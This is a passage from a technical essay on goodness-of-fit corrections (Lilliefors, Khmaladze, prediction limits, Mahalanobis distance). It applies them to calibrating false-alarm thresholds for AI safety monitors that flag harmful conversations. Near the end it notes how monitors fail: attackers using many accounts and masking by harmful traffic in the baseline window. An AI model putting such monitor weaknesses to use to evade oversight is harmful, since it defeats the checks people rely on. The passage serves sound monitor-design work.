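This is why people choose odd-looking numbers such as 399 or 4,999. Novack-Gottshall and Wang use 4,999 by default and consider 1,999 enough in most cases, while Cheng (2015), in *Bootstrap Confidence Bands and Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Simulation Input/Output Modelling*, considers 1,000 usually sufficient. With 4,999 simulations, a p-value near 5% has a random error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a second run could change the test's result only when the p-value is very close to the significance level. Testing at the 0.1% level requires at least 999 simulations, because the p-value from $B$ simulations can't be lower than $1/(B+1)$.

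### When one table is enough

In step 2 the computer draws scores from the fitted curve, which is not quite the true one. For a normal distribution, this makes no difference, because $D$ is pivotal: its null distribution doesn't depend on the true mean and standard deviation. The proof is short. Write each score as $X_i=\mu+\sigma Z_i$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the true mean and standard deviation and $Z_i$ comes from the standard normal distribution. The sample mean is then $\bar X=\mu+\sigma\bar Z$ and the sample standard deviation is $S_X=\sigma S_Z$, so

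$$\frac{X_i-\bar X}{S_X}=\frac{Z_i-\bar Z}{S_Z}$$

The true mean and standard deviation have cancelled. The height of the fitted curve at each score depends only on the left-hand side, and $D$ depends only on those heights. If the homework monitor's developer doubled every score and added 5, last night's sample would become 57, 69, 73, 89 and 97, but its $D$ would still be 0.199.

The same argument works for any family whose members differ only in location (where the curve sits) and scale (how far it is stretched), as long as the estimates move and stretch with the data. David and Johnson (1948) established this in *The Probability Integral Transformation When Parameters Are Estimated from the Sample*, 19 years before Lilliefors published his table. They also found that the result still depends on the family's shape, so Lilliefors needed a second table for the exponential distribution.

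Taking logarithms turns lognormal data into normal data without changing $D$, so Lilliefors's normal table applies directly. The Weibull family also becomes a location-scale family on the logarithmic scale, but it requires a different table.

For these families, refitted simulation is exact even in small samples, apart from random error due to the limited number of simulations. Cheng calls this "probabilistically exact". The simulated scores can come from a standard curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as long as the tester still refits each sample.

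Cui and colleagues also tested the correction in the simulation that showed how rarely the standard cutoff rejects a fitted null. They again used a nominal level of 5%, with 399 refitted simulations for each sample.

| Null distribution | Actual level, standard cutoff | Actual level, refitted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, parameters known | 5.1% | – |
| Normal, mean and variance fitted | 0.0% | 4.4% |
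| Exponential, rate fitted | 0.7% | 5.2% |

The 4.4% is most likely below 5% by chance. Both fitted families are location-scale families, so the true level is 5% in theory, and with 2,000 samples the random error is about half a percentage point.

Simulation can still work where the large-sample theory fails, if the test statistic is pivotal. Cui and colleagues mention a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper limit, which the tester estimates by the largest observation. Durbin's formula for the covariance doesn't apply, because this estimate isn't normally distributed even in large samples. But the upper limit is a scale parameter, so it cancels, and refitted simulation remains exact.

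### Families without a table

The gamma distribution, often used for positive, skewed data, has a shape parameter as well as a scale parameter. Shifting and rescaling a strongly skewed gamma curve can't make it nearly symmetric. The beta distribution, a natural candidate for monitor scores between 0 and 1, has two shape parameters. In these families the null distribution of $D$ depends on the true shape, which the tester doesn't know, so no single table of critical values can be right for every shape.

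The tester can still follow the five steps, but must now draw the simulated scores from the fitted curve rather than from an arbitrary member of the family. The result is approximate, but if the estimated shape is close to the true shape, the simulated distribution of $D$ should also be close to its true distribution. Cheng gives the error as roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under the usual regularity conditions. Stute, González Manteiga and Presedo Quindimil (1993) and Babu and Rao (2004) supplied much of the theory that justifies this method in large samples.

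In small samples, the accuracy of the approximation depends on how well the tester can estimate the parameters. van der Merwe (2014), in *On Determining the Distribution of a Goodness-of-Fit Test Statistic*, tested it with the Anderson-Darling statistic on 112,000 samples from each of several distributions. For three gamma distributions and samples of only 12 or 24 observations, the actual level was between 4.9% and 5.1%. For two generalized Pareto distributions, with 24 observations, it was 3.2% and 2.2%. The generalized Pareto distribution describes the extreme values beyond a high cutoff, and its parameters are known to be hard to estimate. This should concern anyone fitting the upper tail of benign monitor scores, though 24 observations is a very small sample for a deployed system.

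Van der Merwe's remedy is to draw a different set of plausible parameter values for each simulated sample instead of reusing the single best estimate. This raised the levels for the generalized Pareto distributions to 4.3% and 3.9%. It made no visible difference for the gamma distributions, where the simpler method already worked.

Babu and Rao also proposed a version that does not simulate from the fitted curve at all. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, set out the steps. The computer draws $n$ scores from the real sample with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and refits the curve to them. The resampled scores inherit any misfit between the real sample and its curve, and the tester has to subtract it before taking the largest gap:

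$$D^{*}=\sup_x\Big|\big[F_n^{*}(x)-F_{\hat\theta^{*}}(x)\big]-\big[F_n(x)-F_{\hat\theta}(x)\big]\Big|$$

The asterisks mark the resampled data and the curve fitted to them. Without the second bracket, a sample that fits its curve badly would produce resamples that also fit badly, and its $D$ would look typical of theirs. Chandy and colleagues extend the method to scores that depend on one another over time, where the resampling has to keep neighboring scores together.

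### The Khmaladze transformation

In 1981, Estate Khmaladze proposed transforming the gap between the staircase and the curve to remove the distortion, instead of finding new critical values for the distorted gap. One table then applies to every family for which the method works, including the gamma and the beta.

Let $V(x)=\sqrt{n}\,[F_n(x)-F_{\hat\theta}(x)]$ be the scaled gap after fitting. Small errors in the estimated parameters move the fitted curve only in certain directions, one for each parameter. The score function $s(y)$ describes these directions. It lists how fast the logarithm of the curve's density at $y$ changes with each parameter. Put a 1 in front of this list and call the result $h(y)$. The transformation moves along the score axis from left to right and, at each point, uses the scores still to the right to predict the next change in the gap. It then subtracts the accumulated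 predictions. In the notation of this section, the formula that Xia (2026), in *Distribution-free testing of linear type*, gives is

$$\widetilde V(x)=V(x)-\int_{-\infty}^{x}h(y)^{\top}C(y)^{-1}\left[\int_y^{\infty}h(z)\,dV(z)\right]dF(y),\qquad C(y)=\int_y^{\infty}h(z)h(z)^{\top}dF(z)$$

The matrix $C(y)$ measures how much information about the parameters lies above $y$.

To see why this removes the effect of estimation, suppose that fitting has added to the gap a shift of the form $\int_{-\infty}^{x}h(y)^{\top}c\,dF(y)$, where the vector $c$ contains the unknown estimation errors. For this shift, the bracket equals $C(y)c$. Multiplying by $C(y)^{-1}$ gives $c$, so the outer integral equals the shift, and the subtraction cancels it without the tester needing to know $c$.

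In large samples, the transformed process behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, whatever the distribution family. The 5% critical value for its largest distance from zero is 2.24. Xia points out that the tester needs neither resampling nor a separate table for each model. Xia also applies the transformation to a statistic that averages the absolute gaps instead of taking the largest, and derives an explicit formula for its large-sample distribution.

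This method requires more mathematics, because the tester has to work out $h$ and $C$ for the chosen family. Near the highest scores, hardly any information remains to the right, so $C(y)$ is close to zero and its inverse becomes numerically unstable. The critical value is also only a large-sample approximation, whereas refitted simulation of a normal or exponential null is exact at any sample size.

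### Formulas instead of simulation

Simulation is not the only way to get corrected critical values. For a normal curve with fitted mean and standard deviation, Dallal and Wilkinson provided a formula that needs only a calculator. For samples of 5 to 100 observations it is

$$p\approx\exp\!\Big(-7.01256\,D^2(n+2.78019)+2.99587\,D\sqrt{n+2.78019}-0.122119+\frac{0.974598}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1.67997}{n}\Big)$$

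Dallal and Wilkinson's approximation gives a p-value of 0.7% for 50 scores with a $D$ of 0.15. They report that it is, with few exceptions, more accurate than Lilliefors's original table.

The formula was derived only for p-values below 10%, and outside that range it can fail badly. For last night's five scores, with a $D$ of 0.199, it gives a p-value of 1.16, although a probability can't exceed 1. IMSL's *lilliefors normality test* reports every p-value above 0.10 as 0.5 and every one below 0.01 as 0.01. A reader who doesn't know this could mistake the 0.5 for a calculated p-value. The R function that Gross documents in *lillie.test* switches to another approximation when the formula fails.

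Durbin developed more general approximations, which Parker (2012), in *A Comparison of Alternative Approaches to Supremum-Norm Goodness of Fit Tests*, argues have been unduly neglected. The simplest uses only the point where the gap after fitting has its largest variance, since a very large gap will most likely occur near there. Write $v$ for that variance and $k$ for how sharply the variance curves downwards at its peak, measured on the scale of cumulative probability. The probability that the scaled gap exceeds $a$ in one direction is then about

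$$\frac{1}{2v}\sqrt{\frac{2v}{k}}\;e^{-a^2/(2v)}$$

For a normal curve with both parameters fitted, the variance is largest at the median, where $k=1$ and, as in the previous section, $v=0.0908$. Doubling the probability to allow for both directions and setting the result to 5% gives $a=0.908$. Capasso and colleagues got 0.912 from 10,000 simulated samples of 5,000 observations, which differs from the algebraic result by no more than their random error.

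This shortcut fails when the tester knows the standard deviation and estimates only the mean, because the variance is then so flat at its peak that $k$ is zero. Durbin's other two approximations avoid this problem, but one requires a numerical integral and the other the numerical solution of an integral equation. All three are large-sample approximations. For the Anderson-Darling statistic, Kojadinovic and Yan cite Michael Stephens, who expressed its large-sample distribution as a weighted sum of chi-square variables and explained how to compute the weights for normal and exponential curves.

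The analytic methods need not reduce power. In his 2012 working paper, Parker found Durbin's approximations and the Khmaladze transformation about equally powerful, and both better than a simple bootstrap. In the published version, though, *A comparison of alternative approaches to sup-norm goodness of fit tests* (Parker, 2013), tests with Durbin's adjustments had more power in small samples than tests with the transformation, and in some cases more than the parametric bootstrap.

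The strongest practical reason to avoid refitting is computing time. Fitting a normal curve takes almost no time, but gamma, Weibull and mixture fits need a numerical search, and the tester has to repeat it thousands of times. Kojadinovic and Yan replace the refitting with a calculation of how much each observation contributes to the gap. An observation $X_i$ raises the staircase directly, but it also pulls the fitted curve towards itself, and its net contribution at $x$ is

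$$\mathbf 1(X_i\le x)-\psi(X_i)^{\top}\dot F(x)$$

The first term is 1 if the observation lies at or below $x$ and 0 otherwise. In the second, $\psi(X_i)$ is the observation's influence on the estimates and $\dot F(x)$ is the effect of the estimates on the curve. The computer calculates these contributions once, then gives them new random weights in each round and adds them up. In earlier work on models with several variables, this cut computing time from about a day to minutes. Kojadinovic and Yan still recommend the parametric bootstrap for small samples, where it usually has more power and runs quickly anyway.

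*Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for a different family of tests. With $B$ simulations, the parametric bootstrap takes about $B$ times as much computation as a version with random weights. The parametric bootstrap performed better in small samples, but the two had similar power with plenty of data.

All these shortcuts assume that small changes in the data have small, predictable effects on the fit. That is true of a mean or a standard deviation, but not of a procedure that first chooses the number of components in a mixture. Simulation with refitting can still include that choice, because it runs the same fitting program on each simulated sample.

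## Whether the judged data took part in the fit

The corrections in the last two sections lower the critical value, because the operator tests the same scores they used to fit the curve. When the operator fits the curve to one set of scores and tests another, the critical value has to go up. The gap between the tested scores and the curve then contains two independent errors, one from each set, so it tends to be larger than the standard table allows for.

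Using Lilliefors's table when the judged data took no part in the fit is worse than using no correction. With 100 scores and a fixed curve that is exactly right, his 5% critical value would reject the curve about 40% of the time. This matters because a deployed monitor nearly always judges new conversations.

### Fitting on one part of a sample and testing the other

In the Freakonometrics blog post *Lilliefors, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and cross-validation*, the statistician Arthur Charpentier asked whether holding out some data would make the standard p-values valid again. He drew 100,000 samples of 300 values from a normal distribution and ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each in four ways, all at a nominal level of 5%. The last column of the table gives his results.

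| Source of the curve | Values tested | Spread of the gap at the median | Samples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean and standard deviation | 300 | 0.500 | 4.8% |
| Fitted to the same 300 values | 300 | 0.301 | 0.012% |
| Fitted to 200 other values | 100 | 0.574 | 9.3% |
| Fitted to 100 other values | 200 | 0.754 | 24.2% |

Holding out data replaced a test that almost never rejects with one that rejects two to five times too often.

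The spread column comes from a short calculation. Let $n$ be the number of values tested and $m$ the number used for fitting. The errors of the sample and of the fitted curve are now independent, so their variances add. At the median, the sample's share is still 0.25. The curve's share is $1/(2\pi)$ times $n/m$, because its error depends on $m$ while the scale of the standard table depends on $n$. The total is

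$$0.25+\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2\pi}$$

When the curve was fitted to the tested sample, the variance was $0.25-1/(2\pi)$. When the curve is fitted to separate data, the $1/(2\pi)$ term is added instead of subtracted, and it is multiplied by the ratio of tested values to fitting values. With 200 tested values and 100 fitting values, the variance is 0.568, more than twice the 0.25 in the standard table.

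More data won't help if the ratio of fitting cases to tested cases stays the same. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports this for a different kind of test, which compares sets of distributions. With equal numbers of fitting and tested cases, the test's false rejection rate was still wrong at 3,000 samples. The remedy was to use a larger share of the data for fitting as the dataset grew, so that the number of tested cases was roughly the number of fitting cases to the power 0.67. That means about 100 tested cases for 1,000 fitting cases, and about 2,200 for 100,000.

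Charpentier also concluded that the fitting part should be much larger than the tested part. Durbin's large-sample approximation from the previous section gives a false rejection rate of 9.5% when there are twice as many fitting values as tested ones, close to the simulated 9.3%. The rate falls to about 5.9% with ten times as many and about 5.5% with twenty times as many.

A tester who can't spare that much data can instead simulate the right critical value. In each round, the computer draws $m+n$ scores from the fitted curve, refits the curve to the first $m$, and computes $D$ for the other $n$. This is the previous section's refitted simulation with the split added. For a normal curve, the true mean and standard deviation cancel as before, so the same critical value works for every normal distribution with the same $m$ and $n$.

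### Samples that partly overlap

An operator may also test last night's scores against a curve fitted to the whole month, last night included. Let $k$ be the number of cases that are in both the tested sample and the fitting sample. If the estimates are efficient, the variance of the gap at a point $t$ is

$$F_\theta(t)\,[1-F_\theta(t)]+\frac{n-2k}{m}\;g(t)^{\top}I^{-1}g(t)$$

where the last factor is the variance that fitting removed in Durbin's formula. If the two samples are identical, the fraction is $-1$. If they have no case in common, it is $n/m$.

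The fraction is zero when exactly half of the tested cases took part in the fit. Durbin used this in 1976 for the half-sample device. The tester fits the curve to a randomly chosen half of the sample, tests the whole sample against it, and uses the standard table. But the result depends on which half the computer picks. Braun (1978), in *A Simple Method for Testing Goodness of Fit*, also notes that Durbin expected his randomized methods to have poor power.

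Davis and Fernandes (2024), in *Sample Splitting and Assessing Goodness-of-fit of Time Series*, found the same fraction in a different problem. They fit a model to a series of observations and check whether its errors are correlated over time. In the simplest model, each observation is $\beta$ times the previous one plus random noise. For $\beta=0.5$, their formula gives the following variances for the correlation between neighboring errors, relative to its variance for the true noise:

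| Data used to fit | Data checked | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.25 |
| First half | Second half | 1.75 |
| First half | All | 1 |

They also simulated series of 10,000 observations from a more complicated model, fitted the model to the first part of each series and checked the whole series. Fitting to the first 2,000 observations made the correlations too large, fitting to 8,000 or all 10,000 made them too small, and fitting to 5,000 made them match those of true noise. *Generalized Spectral Testing with Sample Splitting* (2026) extends this approach to tests for many kinds of dependence at once.

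The standard table is accurate enough for the operator with a month of traffic, whether or not the fit includes last night's scores. If the month has 30 equally busy nights and the fit includes all of them, last night's scores are a thirtieth of the fitted data. The fraction is then $-1/30$, which reduces the spread at the median by about 1%. If the operator leaves last night out of the fit, the fraction is $+1/29$ and the spread increases by about 1%.

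Braun turned this into a general method. The tester fits the curve to the whole sample, divides the sample into groups, and tests each group separately with the standard table. Braun advises that each group contain at most about 10 to 15% of the sample. At that size, the spread at the median is 3 to 5% too small. Because there are several tests, each needs a stricter level. To keep the overall level at 5% over 30 nights, the operator would test each night at 0.17%.

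Braun wanted to fit a gamma distribution to data on the intervals between births, which already came in groups, but no table of critical values existed for it. His method also works well when a few groups differ from the rest, such as one unusual night in a month of data. Braun proved that if the differing groups are a small enough part of a growing sample, the power of the group-by-group test approaches 1, while a single test on the pooled data rejects hardly more often than its nominal level.

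### A single score

A monitor with a threshold judges one conversation at a time, so $n$ is 1. Suppose the developer of the homework monitor computes the mean $\bar X$ and standard deviation $S$ of $m$ benign scores and flags any score too many standard deviations above the mean.

If the score is one of the $m$, there is a limit to how many standard deviations it can be from the mean. A very high score raises the mean and raises the standard deviation even more. Suppose nine conversations score 30 and one scores 130. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 31.6, so the high score is 2.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the high score were 1,030, the mean would be 130 and the standard deviation 316, so the high score would still be 2.85 standard deviations above the mean.

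No set of ten scores can do better. Let $d$ be the distance of one score from the mean. The other $m-1$ distances must add up to $-d$, so the sum of their squares is at least $d^2/(m-1)$. The sum of all $m$ squares, which is $(m-1)S^2$, is therefore at least $d^2\,m/(m-1)$, and this gives

$$\frac{|d|}{S}\le\frac{m-1}{\sqrt m}$$

In a sample of ten scores, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags scores more than three standard deviations away can't flag anything in the sample used to compute the mean and standard deviation. The sample must have at least 11 scores before the rule can flag any of them.

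A new score has no such limit. Its distance from the sample mean has two independent sources of error, so its variance is $\sigma^2(1+1/m)$. The corresponding variance for a score inside the sample is $\sigma^2(1-1/m)$, because that score has pulled the mean towards itself. (Setting $n=1$ in the fraction $(n-2k)/m$ gives the same $+1/m$ and $-1/m$.) The sample standard deviation also has an error of its own, which Student's t distribution accounts for. The correct limit for a new score, if benign scores are normal, is

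$$\bar X+t_{m-1}\,S\,\sqrt{1+\frac1m}$$

where $t_{m-1}$ is the critical value of the t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. Statisticians call this a prediction limit.

Suppose the developer has 20 benign scores, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and wants a false alarm rate of 1%. The table compares the correct limits with the usual cutoff for a normal distribution, 2.33 standard deviations from the mean.

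| Score being judged | Correct 1% limit, in standard deviations | Threshold | Actual rate with the 2.33 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 | 2.19 | 51.9 | 0.6% |
| Any score, if the mean and standard deviation are known exactly | 2.33 | 53.3 | 1.0% |
| A new score | 2.60 | 56.0 | 1.8% |

If a developer applied the lower limit of 2.19 from the first row to new conversations, the false alarm rate would be 2.3%, further from the target than with no correction.

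The 1.8% is an average over all the sets of 20 scores the developer might have drawn. Some sets give a threshold that is too high and others one that is too low, but the errors don't cancel. The tail of the bell curve gets steeper towards the middle, so lowering the threshold adds more false alarms than raising it by the same amount removes. If the standard deviation comes out 16% too small, a typical error with 20 scores, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.6%. If it comes out 16% too large, the rate falls to 0.3%. The average of these two rates is 1.45%.

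Stricter targets make this worse. With 20 scores and a target of 0.1%, the normal cutoff gives an actual rate of 0.36%. More data fixes the problem for a single new score, though not for $D$ with a fixed split, because one case becomes a negligible fraction of the fitting sample as the sample grows. With 1,000 calibration scores, the actual rate is 0.103%. For a developer with that many scores, the assumption of a normal curve matters much more than the prediction limit, and thresholds taken from ranked scores avoid that assumption.

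Grubbs' test is a standard test for when the developer looks through a sample for its most extreme score. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* describes it as a test for a single outlier in approximately normal data. It has to allow for the score having taken part in the fit and for the developer having picked it because it was the largest. For ten scores, the 5% critical value for the largest one is 2.18 standard deviations, compared with 2.57 if the mean and standard deviation were known in advance. NIST recommends other tests if there may be more than one outlier. Two high scores can both inflate the standard deviation, so that the test detects neither.

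### Distance in many dimensions

The difference between fitted and new cases grows when a monitor compares many numbers at once. Imagine that the homework monitor took 100 numbers from the model's internal activations and measured how far they lie from those of benign conversations. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$D_M^2=(x-\bar x)^{\top}S^{-1}(x-\bar x)$$

where $x$ is the list of $p$ numbers for one conversation, $\bar x$ is the average list and $S$ is now the sample covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula measures distance in each direction in units of the standard deviation in that direction. If the data are normal and the true mean and covariance are known, $D_M^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom and is $p$ on average.

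With estimated values there are two distributions, one for the $m$ points in the fit and one for new points:

$$\text{fitted point: } D_M^2\sim\frac{(m-1)^2}{m}\,\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac p2,\frac{m-p-1}{2}\right)\qquad\text{new point: } D_M^2\sim\frac{p\,(m+1)(m-1)}{m\,(m-p)}\,F_{p,\,m-p}$$

SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure* credits the beta result to Gnanadesikan and Kettenring, who derived it in 1972 from earlier work by Wilks. When $p=1$, the formula for a new point is the square of the prediction limit, and the formula for a fitted point implies the bound from the previous subsection, because a beta variable can't exceed 1.

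The next table applies both to 100 dimensions and 200 normal points.

| Point being judged | Average $D_M^2$ | Correct 1% limit | Share above 135.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 200 | 99.5 | 122 | under 0.01% |
| Any point, if the mean and covariance are known exactly | 100 | 135.8 | 1% |
| A new point | 204 | 320 | 97% |

A developer who used the chi-square limit of 135.8 would see no false alarms among the 200 fitting points but would flag nearly every benign conversation after launch. No fitting point can have a squared distance from the mean above 198, which is less than the average for new points.

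This happens because 200 points are too few to estimate the 5,050 separate entries of the covariance matrix. In some directions the 200 points happen to vary much less than the distribution does. The formula divides by these variances, so a new point, which varies by the normal amount, looks far away. On average, the inverse of the sample covariance matrix is 199/98 times the true inverse, or about twice as large. The fitting points don't look far away, because they lie close together in the directions whose variance is underestimated.

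The average over the fitting points is no use as a check either. It equals $p(m-1)/m$ for any data, normal or not, so a developer learns nothing about the fit from an average of 99.5. More data helps here too. With 10,000 points, the average for a new point is 101.

Factory engineers have long used different limits for data that took part in the fit and for new data. Their control charts raise an alarm when a product's measurements drift, and they use these charts in two phases. In Phase I they check the data from which they estimate the normal behavior of the process, and in Phase II they check new output. *Multivariate Control Charts*, a textbook chapter, gives a limit based on the beta distribution for individual measurements in Phase I and one based on the F distribution in Phase II. Noor and Djauhari (2010) explain that the limits differ because the measurement is independent of the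 estimated mean and covariance only in Phase II.

One of the chapter's examples shows that a judged case can take part in only some of the fit. The data consist of 20 groups of four products, with two measurements on each product, and the engineer judges the average of each group. As usual, the Phase I limit is lower than the Phase II limit, at 11.04 compared with 12.20. The Phase I formula multiplies a value of the F distribution by $m-1$, where $m$ is the number of groups, and the Phase II formula multiplies the same value by $m+1$. But the limit with a known mean and covariance would be 10.45, so even the groups that took part in the fit need a higher limit than that. The engineer estimates the covariance from the differences between products within each group, and for normal data these are independent of the group averages. The judged averages therefore helped to set the center of the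 distribution but not its spread, and the uncertainty about the spread raises the limit by more than their part in setting the center lowers it.

The sign also changes when the tester uses many distances together to check whether the data are normal at all. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, worked on software that reads symbols from maps. He cites a result by Koziol for distances computed from a mean and covariance fitted to the same points. At a squared distance $u$, fitting subtracts

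$$\frac{2}{p}\,\big[u\,\gamma_p(u)\big]^2$$

from the variance of the gap, where $\gamma_p$ is the density of the chi-square distribution. Hjort then fitted the mean and covariance to a separate part of the sample. His formula looks different, but with some algebra it adds exactly the same term, multiplied by $n/m$. He suggested fitting to between half and three-quarters of the data, then exchanging the roles of the parts and testing again. He didn't rely on a large fitting part to make the added term negligible, but built it into a corrected chi-square test.

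### Estimates that ignore some of the data

Lowering the critical value for fitted data is right if the estimates are efficient. Inefficient estimates may shrink the statistic less, or not at all, because their extra noise can outweigh their correlation with the sample in the general covariance formula that Cui and colleagues give.

Suppose the operator knows the standard deviation and centers the bell curve on the sample median instead of the mean. The fitted curve and the staircase both pass through one half at the sample median, so in large samples the gap between them almost disappears at the true median. But at 1.5 standard deviations from the center, the spread of the gap is 0.259, compared with 0.250 for a known curve and 0.213 for a curve centered on the sample mean. The largest gap still tends to be smaller than for a known curve, since it usually occurs nearer the middle, but Lilliefors's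 table would not be right for it.

Fitting the curve to a small enough part of the sample can make the statistic grow, even in the middle of the distribution. If the operator fits the curve to 100 of 300 scores and then tests all 300, the fraction $(n-2k)/m$ is $+1$, and the spread at the median rises from 0.50 to 0.64. The critical value then has to go up, even though every score in the fit is also in the test.

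Robust estimates deliberately leave some data out of the fit. An operator who suspects that last night's traffic contains some harmful conversations doesn't want them to influence the fit. The minimum covariance determinant estimator looks for the most tightly clustered subset of the points, often about half of them, and computes the mean and covariance mainly from that subset. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) applies it to 13 measurements on a set of wines. Seven wines are clear outliers by their robust distances, but none are flagged by the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

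The same article warns that the usual chi-square cutoff often flags too many points when the distances are robust. With the ordinary covariance matrix, it flags too few of the fitted points. The robust distances differ even though the estimator searched a sample that included all the wines, probably because a point outside the chosen subset has little influence on the estimates, so its distance behaves like that of a new point. For small samples, the article recommends an approximation based on the F distribution, the same family that describes the distances of new points under the ordinary covariance matrix.

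Simulation works for these estimates too. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (2026) simulates cutoffs for robust distances in finite samples. It follows a method that Cerioli and colleagues proposed in 2009 for normal data, but replaces the normal distribution with a multivariate Student's t, which produces extreme values more often. An operator who simulates a cutoff this way has to repeat the subset search on every simulated sample.

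## Safety monitors that meet the conditions for the correction

A deployed monitor usually judges new conversations, but developers and operators also run checks that judge the same data they fitted. Lilliefors's correction may be right for these. The argument for using it has four premises:

1. The developer used the judged data in the fit.
2. The benign scores come from a family of distributions that the developer can simulate.
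3. The developer can repeat the whole fitting procedure on simulated data.
4. The benign cases are independent of one another, or the developer can simulate their dependence.

If all four are true, refitted simulation gives the right critical value, and the standard table gives the wrong one.

### Objections to the premises

Most monitors fail the first premise. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to the activations of six language models on safe examples alone, then scored other examples. Lilliefors's table would make such a detector's threshold too low. The premise determines only the direction of the correction, however. Simulation still works without it, as long as the simulation uses the same split as the real monitor between the data used for fitting and the data being judged. The monitor in *Bootstrap-Calibrated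 Spectral Divergence Tests for Online Detection of Covariance Matrix Changes* (2026) compares a recent window of data with a historical baseline. Each round of its simulation generates both sets of data and re-estimates both covariance matrices, so the critical value accounts for the estimation error in each.

The second premise is the hardest to defend, because real scores rarely follow a named family. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) tested AI models' scores on public benchmarks for normality and rejected it for all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and all 56 tasks of MTEB, which tests numerical representations of text. Benchmark scores are bounded and often discrete, and so are many monitor scores. A simulation also can't produce kinds of benign conversation that were missing from the data used to fit it. When Chen and colleagues tried their detectors on unfamiliar benign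 data, false alarm rates ranged from 12% to 92% before recalibration.

One approach is to resample the real scores and subtract their misfit, as Babu and Rao proposed. Another is to design the monitor so that its null distribution is known. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) does this for watermark detectors, which look for a statistical signal hidden in a language model's choice of words. In text without a watermark, the detector's inputs are uniform random numbers, whoever wrote the text. The thresholds were set using 4,999 simulated sequences. Of these, 249 (4.98%) crossed the threshold reported in detail, which had a target of 5%. The simulation needs no refitting because the detector estimates no parameters from the text. Few monitors of harmful content could work this way, since no one controls how benign users write.

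The simulation only has to repeat the steps that used the judged data, so a neural network trained on other data can stay as it is. If a developer chose a rule after looking at the judged scores, for example in plots, the simulation can't readily repeat that choice, and the only good remedy is to write the rule down and apply it to new data. Leaving out an estimation step can make a test invalid. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) pools several tests of whether one observation fits a model, and finds that simply plugging in the estimated covariance makes the pooled test invalid, so its simulation estimates the covariance again each time. On a risk model for nine currencies, the resulting test rejected at close to its nominal rate in calm years.

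Conversations are often not independent, and this can matter more than the correction. Suppose 20 users of the homework assistant each send the same request five times. The 100 scores have the same empirical distribution as one score per user, so the corrected 5% critical value is 0.192 rather than 0.089, the value for 100 independent scores. Even the uncorrected value for 100 scores, 0.136, is too low. An operator who can link conversations to users can simulate users instead of conversations, but this fails against an attacker with many accounts.

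Dependence is easier to handle when the monitor creates it, for example by comparing overlapping windows of data. *Error Propagation in Spectral Functionals of Shrinkage Covariance Estimators* (2026) does this with financial data. It simulates one continuous series long enough to cover both windows, then applies the same estimator to each window. This requires two fits per simulated series on every date the monitor runs.

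### Checking that benign scores are normal

Suppose the developer of the homework monitor wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%. They collect 500 benign scores, check that the scores are normally distributed, and set the threshold at the mean plus 3.09 standard deviations. This check is the Lilliefors test. The developer uses the same scores to fit the curve and test it, the null hypothesis is that the scores come from a family of distributions, and refitting takes almost no time. If the conversations are also independent, all four premises hold, and the developer should compare $D$ with about 0.040 instead of the standard 0.061.

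Passing the check is weak evidence that the threshold is right, though. Suppose that one benign conversation in a hundred quotes a violent novel and scores around 70 instead of 30, with the same standard deviation of 10. The benign scores as a whole then have a mean of 30.4 and a standard deviation of 10.8, which puts the threshold at 63.7. The actual false alarm rate is about 0.8%, eight times the target. But the largest gap between the true distribution and its fitted curve is only 0.020, half the critical value, so the scores will usually pass the check.

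$D$ detects errors in the far tail poorly because it measures differences in cumulative probability, and the tail contains very little probability. If a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign conversations actually flags 1%, the gap at the threshold is 0.009, which reaches the corrected critical value at about 9,700 scores. If it actually flags 0.2%, the gap is 0.001, and reaching the critical value takes about 785,000 scores.

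A rejection isn't much more informative, because the misfit may lie in the middle of the distribution, where it has no effect on the threshold. Scores capped at 100 might also have a shorter upper tail than a normal curve, which would make the threshold stricter than necessary.

The developer can instead count the benign scores above the fitted threshold. Among 500 normally distributed scores, the expected count is 0.5, and a count of three or more occurs a little over 1% of the time. In the example with the violent novel, a count that high occurs about three-quarters of the time. The count also meets the correction's premises. Like $D$, it is pivotal, so one refitted simulation works for every normal curve. The correction can therefore be used to check the threshold, provided the developer applies it to a statistic that measures the tail.

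How much normality matters depends on what the assumption is used for. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested the success rates of AI agents for normality in 12 groups of ten runs each. Eleven groups passed, though the paper warns that ten runs are too few to confirm normality. The one failure is unremarkable, since 12 tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one failure even if all the groups are normal. The paper needed normality only to estimate how many runs a comparison requires, which depends mostly on the middle of the distribution. A threshold three standard deviations from the mean depends on the tail, so it needs much stronger evidence of normality.

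*Adaptive NAD* (2024), a monitor for network attacks, sets its threshold from a percentile of a fitted normal distribution. It uses a normal distribution because that fitted the scores of ordinary traffic better than the other candidates did. The best-fitting candidate can still be wrong in the tail, and a simulation of this procedure would have to repeat the choice of distribution.

### Baselines that contain the suspect traffic

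Some monitors compute a mean and standard deviation from a recent window of traffic instead of a fixed baseline, and flag whatever lies far from the mean. Harmful conversations in the window raise the mean and standard deviation, which makes those conversations harder to detect, an effect statisticians call masking.

The table shows the effect on a version of the homework monitor that flags scores more than three standard deviations above the mean of a large window. Benign conversations still score 30 on average, and harmful ones 60.

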